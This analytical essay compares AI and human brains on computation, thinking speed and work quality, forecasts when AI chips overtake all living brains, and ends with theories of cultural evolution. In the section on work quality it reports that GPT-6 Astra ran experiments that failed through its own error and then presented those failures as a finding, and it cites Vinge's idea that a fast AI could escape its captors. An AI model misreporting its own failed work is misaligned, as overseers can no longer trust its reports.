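The two measures imply very different amounts of computation for the same amount of thought. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain that thinks 380 words per minute does about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per token. GPT-5 needed 200 to 1,200 times less per token, and Kimi K2.6 needs nearly 2,000 times less, excluding attention over its context. Equating a model's token with a token of human thought therefore assumes that the model gets the same value from a tiny fraction of the computation.

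This is partly because the brain measure includes everything a brain does, such as sight and movement, while the token measure counts only words. It therefore leaves out even useful thinking done without words, such as a mechanic's sense of why an engine sounds wrong.

A model also needs more tokens than a person on some tasks. A person thinks roughly 30,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many on METR's hour-long tasks. Even so, it used less computation than a brain. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a day's worth of such tasks took between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 6 to 360 times less than a brain does in eight hours. On other tasks a model needs fewer tokens than a person. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

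The estimate of the brain's computation may be too high. With the low figure of 10^13 FLOP/s, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 would have matched 35 million brains at work, five times Epoch AI's median. The methods therefore differ by no more than the uncertainty about the brain.

For jobs that models can already do, the METR comparison deserves the most weight, because it measures what each side needed to produce the same result. It can't determine how many copies would match a whole person, let alone humanity, because it covers only programming tasks that models complete. For tasks that a model fails however long it works, there is no token count to use in the calculation.

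### How good is an agent's work?

An hour of an agent's time counts as an hour of a person's only if the work is as good. Epoch AI has tested how well models do its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design. Employees graded the models by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

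The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even with many examples of Epoch's style.

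Newer models have not closed the gap. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index of general AI capability. But when Hong (2026) tested it, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's tasks later that month, none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

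Multiplying the number of agents by 0.65 would be a mistake, because the marks may have come from the easier parts of each task, and Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. Somebody has to find and fix the errors, which can take more skill than the agent's part of the job. Suppose 100 million agents run without a break, matching the hours of 420 million full-time workers, and each hour of their work takes a competent person ten minutes to check. Checking alone would occupy 70 million people full time, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

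Extra copies can make up for some weaknesses. If a model succeeds at a task once in ten attempts and a computer can recognise the successes, running ten times as many copies will make up for the failures. Extra copies help less with a failure like Astra's, because the mistake can't be detected from the results.

The right discount therefore varies by task and can disappear suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

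## How much faster than a person can one AI think?

In ordinary use, the leading models of 2026 write only about eight times as fast as a person thinks in words. People often conclude that AI must think millions of times faster than they do, because the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, while the connections between brain cells typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second.

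### Why clock speed is misleading

One tick of a processor's clock is far too short for any useful step of a model's work. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives timings for Nvidia's A100 chip, which ticks 1.4 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two grids of numbers, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

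A language model needs a long chain of these multiplications for every token. With 100 layers and two multiplications in each, a token takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model writes about 50 tokens per second. The chip can't start on the next token early, because the model needs the previous one as input. The chip can work on hundreds of other requests in the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make any single copy faster.

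In the comments on the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips pointed out that a brain has dedicated wiring for every connection, and that a machine could too. Such a machine might run one to two million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Someone replied that signals would take too long to cross it. At a million times human speed, the machine has to finish each token in 120 nanoseconds, during which light travels only 36 metres. The engineer thought a careful layout could solve this, but agreed that nobody would build the machine, because the same silicon earns far more when many users share it.

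### What limits one copy

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how fast today's chips can run a model. When the text is short, two delays matter most. Reading the parameters for every token goes faster when more chips share the work, but combining the chips' results, about four times per layer, takes longer. In the simplest version of the calculation:

time per token = size of model / (chips × memory bandwidth) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

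Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, about 3.3 terabytes for an H100. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes, which gives these speeds:

| H100 chips | Reading parameters | Combining results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The best number of chips is about 26. Adding more makes the model slower, however much the operator is willing to spend.

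At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to:

layers^(2/3) × (size of model / memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth doubles the speed. Chips made by the company Groq have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so by this rule they should run models about 2.9 times faster. Erdil found that Groq ran models two to three times faster than the fastest provider using Nvidia chips.

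Larger models are slower because they have more parameters to read and usually more layers. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters, as it roughly did in one well-known series of models, the two effects together make speed fall with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times larger runs at half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest, and the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the larger two.

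Better chips have increased the number of copies we can run much more than the speed of each copy. Erdil estimates that each new Nvidia generation raises speed by about 25% at a given cost per token, whereas the world's total capacity to run models more than triples every year.

### Draft models and specialised chips

Operators can partly avoid having a large model write one token at a time by using a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes little longer than writing one token because the chips read its parameters only once. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues from there. The rule for accepting guesses ensures the text is statistically the same as if the large model had written all of it.

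If the large model accepts each guess 80% of the time, drafts of five tokens yield about 3.4 tokens per pass. At that rate, longer drafts can't raise the average above five. Running the small model also takes time, which reduces the gain. Erdil estimates that this method, called speculative decoding, roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions make models about three times as fast.

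Specialised chips can run models even faster by keeping the whole model in memory on the chips themselves. Cerebras makes chips the size of an entire silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of such memory. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how the company would spread Kimi K3, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, over 59 wafers. The parameters stay in place, and only intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer. Each hop takes about 2 microseconds, so a token spends about a tenth of a millisecond moving between wafers. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size.

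*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Cerebras also runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. That is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. Large models can also run much faster than usual on standard Nvidia chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Astra's fastest mode on these chips generates tokens up to eight times faster than its normal mode.

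A person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Tokens per second | Speed relative to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1× |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | 8× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 150 | 18× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 89× |
| Multi-trillion-parameter models on Cerebras | 1,000–2,000 | 120–240× |

The GPT-4 figure comes from the 2023 essay *What will GPT 2030 look like*, which predicted that models in 2030 would write at five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. Ordinary services in 2026 are already slightly faster than the central forecast, and the fastest are far above the top of the range.

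### How long a whole task takes

If a model writes ten times as fast as a person thinks but needs ten times as many tokens for the same task, it finishes no sooner than the person. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on METR's hour-long programming tasks. Writing that many would take between 25 minutes and four hours at Fable 5's speed, and between 2 and 22 minutes at 750 tokens per second. These times are somewhat too long if the count includes text the model read, because a model reads much faster than it writes.

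Developers can therefore speed up work by making models less wordy, but they can lose the benefit of faster chips if they make models reason for longer. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models' answers to test questions were getting longer.

Cerebras has timed whole sets of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and had comparable accuracy. Sol Ultrafast was seven times faster overall, although it writes tokens 11 times faster. On GDPval, a test of office work such as legal briefs and financial models, the Ultrafast version of Sol finished 5.6 times faster than the standard version, with no loss of quality. Er doesn't give times for people doing the same work.

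When an AI agent writes faster, its whole task can speed up by less, because the agent also runs programs, searches files and waits for replies. If it spends 90% of its time writing and 10% waiting for its tools, writing ten times faster makes the whole task only 5.3 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only ten times faster.

The first AI to reach human level at some task may be slow at it. In 1997 Deep Blue played chess about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. A commenter on the clock-speed essay notes that chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more time.

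On the other hand, *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that current speeds are far below the physical limit. A Cerebras system finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds, and the paper suggests that this could fall to around 10 milliseconds. A manufacturer could build the model's parameters permanently into a chip, run the chip hotter and faster, and merge several layers into one. Developers could also shorten the model's reasoning and give it a much larger vocabulary, so that a few tokens would express a whole program. Some of these changes could make the model less capable, and a chip with fixed parameters would be out of date when the next model came out. Erdil's calculation takes the number of steps as given, but several of these changes would reduce it.

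### Trading copies for speed

An operator with a fixed number of chips can run many slower copies or fewer faster ones, but the faster ones do less work in total. *What will GPT 2030 look like* gives the rule that copies can run k² times faster if total output falls by a factor of k. The rule works because operators can split a model's multiplications along three dimensions. Halving all three spreads the work over eight times as many chips and leaves each chip with a quarter as much data to move. If moving data is the bottleneck, the job finishes four times faster on eight times as many chips, so each chip produces half as much in a given time.

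With k at 5, one copy at 125 times human speed replaces 125 copies at 5 times human speed. By the essay's own rule, 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed would therefore become 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. The essay mistakenly gives 360,000, which would increase total output fivefold.

Even this is optimistic at high speeds, because the rule ignores the time chips spend combining results. In Erdil's full calculation, a cost-effective arrangement for GPT-4 uses 100 H100s to serve 213 requests at once, each at 61 tokens per second. The highest possible speed is 106 tokens per second, which takes 460 chips working on a single request. That request runs 1.7 times faster, but each chip produces over 500 times fewer tokens per second. An operator could get most of the extra speed with a much smaller loss of output per chip.

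Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows the same pattern. In theory, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could serve 870 requests at about 770 tokens per second each, or 100 requests at about 1,090. Serving fewer requests makes each about 40% faster but cuts total output by more than 80%. On real chips, Epoch AI found a further delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which limits each request to about 200 steps per second. Speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per step, can raise the speed to several hundred tokens per second.

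Customers pay more for speed because the cost of the chips is spread over fewer tokens. Erdil found that his calculation matched real services best if customers value a token about eight times as much when it is delivered twice as fast.

### A million copies at 50 times human speed

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. In its *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects that by the end of 2027 the leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

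The forecast's detailed table gives lower figures than its summary, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. That speed is about 51 times a person's, close to the summary's 50. But the summary also equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which would be 79 times a human speed of 380 words per minute. Multiplying copies by speed gives about 31 million human-equivalents from the table and 50 million from the summary.

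Both versions assume that the company has 10,000 specialised chips, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. No such chip existed when Dean wrote, and the forecast expects AI to help design it. With 1,000 of these chips and a model of 10 trillion parameters, Dean calculates that the company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Together, the faster copies would produce about a fifteenth as many tokens per second.

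The forecast allows too little time for communication between chips. It projects 300,000 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027. On Dean's figures for memory, that speed requires splitting each copy across about four chips. The model has 250 layers, and the chips combine results four times per layer, which leaves at most 4.3 microseconds for each exchange. Erdil allows 6.8 microseconds just to start an exchange on Nvidia hardware. Speculative decoding could make up the difference, and Dean is fairly confident that communication would not change the results much.

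The forecast relies on the company shrinking its best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by the end of 2027 while making it far more intelligent. This depends on the scenario's assumption that AI has sped up research enormously. The speed is the most plausible part, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already running at 89 times human speed in August 2026. Running hundreds of thousands of such copies on 6% of one company's hardware is much more doubtful.

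At 50 times human speed, a copy would do a year's thinking in a little over a week. A working year of 2,000 hours would take 40 hours, and a forty-year career about ten weeks. If the copy needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person, as GPT-5 did on programming tasks, a year's thinking would take between three weeks and eight months. Waiting for experiments would add to these times.

Faster copies also need people's attention more often. *What will GPT 2030 look like* guesses that a model will be able to work for several human-equivalent days before it gets stuck and needs a person to reset or redirect it. If that means three days, a copy running at 50 times human speed would need help every 86 minutes. If each of those interruptions took ten minutes of a person's time, 600,000 copies would need about 70,000 people on duty at all times.

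### A dog's mind at high speed

A faster mind may still be unable to do what a better mind can. The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

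The objection is strongest where a model lacks an ability. When GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported its own failed runs as a discovery in Epoch AI's tests, running it 50 times faster would only have produced the same report sooner. Extra speed, like extra copies, does help when a computer can identify the occasional success.

In direct competition, speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand that can win every game of rock-paper-scissors. A fast camera detects which shape the opponent's hand is starting to make, and the robot makes the winning one before the person has finished. Vinge thought that a mind running a million times faster than its captors would find a way to escape within a few years of its own time, or a couple of minutes of theirs.

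Unlike a thousand years of a dog's thought, a thousand years of human thought can certainly produce new insights. But those insights have come from many people, with each generation starting fresh. Vinge doubted that one human-level mind could keep producing them without growing, and thought that within a few millennia it would only repeat itself. At 50 times human speed, a copy of a human-level AI would reach 3,000 years of experience in 60 years, and at a million times, in about a day.

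## When could AI computation overtake that of living brains?

If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it did over the past year, it will match the 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s of all living human brains in about 2032. The date is 2027 with the low estimate of the brain's computation and 2037 with the high estimate. Sustaining that growth until 2032 or 2037 would require spending and power use that the world economy could hardly support.

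### What Moravec and Kurzweil expected

Early forecasters usually tried to predict when a cheap computer would match one brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He thought nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitating one person, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when the computers running them cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling about every year, and Moravec expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030.

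The hardware arrived early. The 2022 gaming card that Byrnes had in mind performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, although its operations are less flexible than the general-purpose instructions Moravec counted. But Moravec assumed "very efficient programs", and no program yet gets a person's full range of abilities out of one gaming card. Companies didn't wait for cheap machines to develop AI, because they can sell the use of one trained model to millions of customers. Colossus 2 alone performs about 15 million times Moravec's figure for a brain.

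The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, assumes 10^16 calculations per second for one brain and 10^26 for a human race of ten billion. It fits a curve to the computers of the 20th century, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

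Kurzweil's curve gets steeper because he believed the doubling time for computing power per dollar was shrinking, from three years early in the 20th century to one year by 2005. On this curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and that of the whole human race in about 2049.

An H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's curve gives 170 times as much for that year. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* finds a similar gap, about a hundredfold, in Kurzweil's own data for 2023. The doubling time had stopped shrinking, and Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that pace, $1,000 will buy 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2043 and 10^26 in the 2120s. By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate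 for the brain to 10^14 FLOP/s, which $1,000 should buy by about 2027.

Kurzweil also forecast when machines together would match all living human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then add 10^26 calculations per second, equal to the combined capacity of all living human brains. Spending is ahead of this forecast, with investment in AI chips and data centres alone approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, but performance per dollar is far behind. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, 10^26 FLOP/s of new chips would cost about $210 trillion in 2032, nearly twice what the world economy now produces in a year.

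AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil counted the computers made in one year, when he should have counted all the computers in use. This matters little while production grows quickly. If total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of it is less than a year old.

### How many AI chips are running?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to install, or 12 million if it takes six.

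Sales since then give a rough total for the end of 2026. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If they kept that pace, total sales reached about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and most of those chips should be running by the end of the year. Google's chips fit this projection. Their supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure three quarters earlier.

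At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 42 million H100-equivalents perform 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. On the central estimate, that equals the computation of 42 million brains, or one brain for every 195 people alive.

This total could reasonably be twice as high or less than half as high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 does about twice as many operations as it does at 16 bits. But chips in use fall well short of their rated speed. The count leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and includes chips that have since worn out, though the stock has grown so quickly that old chips make up little of it.

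Many of these chips are not running anything like a human-level system. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some of the rest runs software that selects advertisements and the posts people see on Instagram.

### Crossing dates

Epoch AI found that the total capacity of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but only 2.6-fold over the latest year. The earlier rate includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

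At a constant growth rate, the time left is:

years = ln(brains' FLOP/s ÷ chips' FLOP/s) / ln(growth per year)

The ratio is about 195 on the central estimate, so the chips would catch up in 5.5 years if their total computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, and in 4.4 years if it grew 3.3-fold. The last column of the table assumes that spending on chips stops rising after 2027. Each year's purchases would then add about 1.3 times as much computing power as the previous year's, solely because chips improve.

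| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 3.3-fold growth | 2.6-fold growth | Spending flat after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | mid-2027 | autumn 2027 | autumn 2027 |
| 10^15 | spring 2031 | mid-2032 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | spring 2035 | spring 2037 | about 2057 |

While the stock of AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the overtaking date by less than five years. If growth depends on better chips alone, the same error moves it by about 17 years. At the faster rate, counting 8-bit operations brings the date forward by about nine months, and assuming that chips achieve 40% of their rated speed delays it by a year.

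A single company could not match the computation of all living brains much sooner than the world as a whole. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, OpenAI would match all living brains in early 2032, a few months before the world's chips would at 2.6-fold annual growth. That is impossible because the world's chips include OpenAI's. Epoch AI gives a similar example. If two companies that together had 20% of the world's AI computing power quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the total.

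### Why capacity to run agents is growing faster

The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run agents is partly due to better memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

AI would overtake human brains much sooner if the comparison were in words instead of operations. The Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could match about 26% of humanity's verbal thought if they ran typical coding agents, or 2% if they ran long coding sessions. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it would reach 100% in late 2026 for the typical agents and in mid-2028 for the long sessions.

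Applying the 4.6-fold rate to the brain's FLOP/s, which would give a crossing in mid-2030, would mix two different measures. Better memory lets a chip use more of its rated speed on a given model, but not exceed it. Once memory no longer limits the number of agents, that number can grow only as fast as arithmetic capacity, unless the models come to need less arithmetic.

### Does better software bring the date forward?

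The "effective compute" of Genewein and colleagues, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, growth by a factor of 195 takes 2.3 years, so AI computation would overtake that of living brains in spring 2029. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Multiplying 13 by the 2.6-fold growth in chips would bring the date forward to mid-2028.

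Neither calculation works, because the target is again a number of operations, and better algorithms do not increase the number a computer can perform. Carlsmith's brain estimate also assumes that the right software is already available. Effective compute compares today's AI with earlier AI, so a threefold improvement on last year's model does not measure how either model compares with a brain.

Multiplying the price trend by the growth in chips also counts some progress twice. The price of AI performance falls partly because chips get cheaper, which also helps companies buy more of them. Genewein and colleagues add that competition between sellers and more efficient ways of serving customers have lowered prices too. A price cut that only reduces a seller's profit doesn't increase the amount of thinking AI can do.

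Better software would, however, increase the number of copies of a human-level system that the chips could run. Suppose that the first such system appears at the start of 2030 and needs 10^17 FLOP/s per copy. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world's chips would by then perform 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, enough for 7.4 million copies. If algorithms then cut the computation per copy by two-thirds each year, the number of copies would grow 7.8-fold a year and pass eight billion in mid-2033, when each copy would need about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This calculation can multiply software and hardware gains because it starts from what an actual system needs. Nobody knows that figure yet, and a system that needed only 10^15 FLOP/s at the start would reach eight billion copies more than two years sooner.

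These savings apply to a fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years. But users may prefer to spend the savings on larger models, especially when they have opponents. For example, a company defending its network gains little from running an older model cheaply if attackers are using a newer one.

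### Memory, packaging and silicon

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are joined in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025. They can get little more by outbidding other customers, so further growth has to come from new factories.

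Suppliers have expanded quickly so far. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. Sales of high-bandwidth memory about doubled between 2024 and 2025, but memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

Processors were easier to get, because the same four designers used only about 12% of the most advanced ones. AI's use could grow roughly eightfold before it took all of 2025's output, leaving none for phones and laptops. The speed of each chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, so 2.6-fold annual growth in computing power requires about 1.6 times as many chips each year. At that rate, AI would need all of 2025's output by about 2030, two years before the central crossing date. TSMC is building more factories, but from then on their capacity would have to grow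 roughly as fast as AI's use of chips.

### What the crossing would cost

Amazon's site in New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or $50,000 each including the buildings and power equipment. On the central estimate, matching the computation of all living brains would take 8.2 billion H100-equivalents. If the cost halves every two and a half years, that many would cost about $66 trillion at mid-2032 prices. Companies would have to buy over 60% of them in the final year, for about $40 trillion, roughly a third of what the world now produces annually.

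Money for expanding AI computing is already getting tight. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by five of them, including Microsoft and Amazon, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Epoch AI concludes that AI computing can sustain its fastest recent growth only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. AI that could do most human jobs might pay for such an expansion, but developers would need to build it before the money for more chips runs out.

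The low brain estimate avoids this problem. It requires about 82 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice the number running now. The world should have that many in 2027, even if growth slows soon afterwards.

### How much power brains and chips use

At 20 watts each, all living brains together use about 164 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including cooling and other equipment, which is close to New York State's peak demand. On the central estimate, these chips would use nearly a fifth as much power as the world's brains to do about 1/410 of the brains' computation, so brains do about 75 times as much computation per watt. On the low estimate, the chips are already slightly more efficient than brains.

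Counting only the brain's 20 watts overstates its advantage, because a brain can't work without a body. A resting person uses about 100 watts, which comes to 820 gigawatts for everyone alive and reduces the brain's advantage to a factor of 15.

The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, so 2.6-fold annual growth in computing power raises power use nearly 1.9-fold. At that rate, by late 2028 AI would have more power capacity than all human brains use, and by the end of 2030 it would have about 660 gigawatts. Epoch AI projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if growth continues, so 660 gigawatts would run more than seventy of them. In mid-2032, the central estimate for when AI computation overtakes that of living brains, AI would need around 1,400 gigawatts, or about 40% of the electricity the world now generates.

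Governments and power companies are unlikely to add that much power in under six years. If AI's power use levelled off at 164 gigawatts, the same as all living brains use, chips would have to be 75 times as efficient as the 2025 stock to match the brains' computation. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take almost 13 years, until late 2038.

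## Is a civilisation more than the sum of its brains?

In 8000 BC there were about 5 million people, so human brains now do about 1,600 times as much computation in total as they did then. People today can fly across an ocean or survive an infected wound because they inherit knowledge, tools and institutions that earlier people built up. The increase in total computation doesn't explain these abilities, since each brain does about as much computation as it did 10,000 years ago.

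Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes using technology. Human intelligence has changed little, so nearly all the growth in what people can do has been in techne. Adding up the FLOP/s of brains measures only intelligence. If everyone lost all inherited knowledge overnight, along with every tool and record, their brains would still perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but most people would soon starve.

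### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that a society works like a large brain with people as its neurons. In their view, no genius produces an invention alone, just as no neuron has a thought by itself. People copy others, make small changes and mistakes, and pass on whatever works best. Over generations this produces techniques that nobody could have invented in one lifetime and that nobody has to understand fully. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*, a review, describes knowledge that a group has but no single member does.

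Many inventions fit this account. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently, after both had read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. Charles Goodyear discovered how to toughen rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove, and he saw the value of the accident because a rubber company had already shown him the problem. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that these are selected cases and that nobody has systematically studied a random sample of inventions.

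A society's rate of innovation may depend on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another and how much their attempts vary. On Pacific islands, larger and better-connected populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Larger cities also produce more patents per person. But these are correlations, and cities may have more patents partly because inventors move there.

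### How a small population can lose a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich had earlier described part of this process mathematically. The model in Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, has N learners who each try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. Luck and experimentation spread the results out by an amount β, so a few learners may do better than the person they copied. The next generation copies the best of them. The average skill, z, changes each generation by:

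Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from copying the best of N people. Average skill rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a difficult skill with α = 8 and β = 1, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.9 per generation, but with 1,000 it falls by 0.5. An easier skill with α = 6 needs only about 230 learners, so it would keep improving in both groups.

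More accurate copying can help as much as adding many more learners, because the benefit of extra learners grows only with the logarithm of their number, N. Cutting the copying loss, α, from 8 to 6 has the same effect as multiplying N by 7.4.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, of whom perhaps 800 were potential learners of any one craft. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, such as boomerangs and fishing nets. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone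 tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to learn to make than bone tools.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. They also doubt that learners copy the most skilled person. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. Six of the eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk, found that population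 size had no effect.

In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that the 2004 model already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the most skilled person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change a tenth as fast, but the population needed to maintain them stays the same. They also object that studies finding no effect used census counts instead of the number of people who share information. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

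The reply successfully defends the equation but makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people a prehistoric toolmaker could learn from. The reply also doesn't answer the point about bone tools, so Tasmania is weak evidence that a smaller population loses difficult skills.

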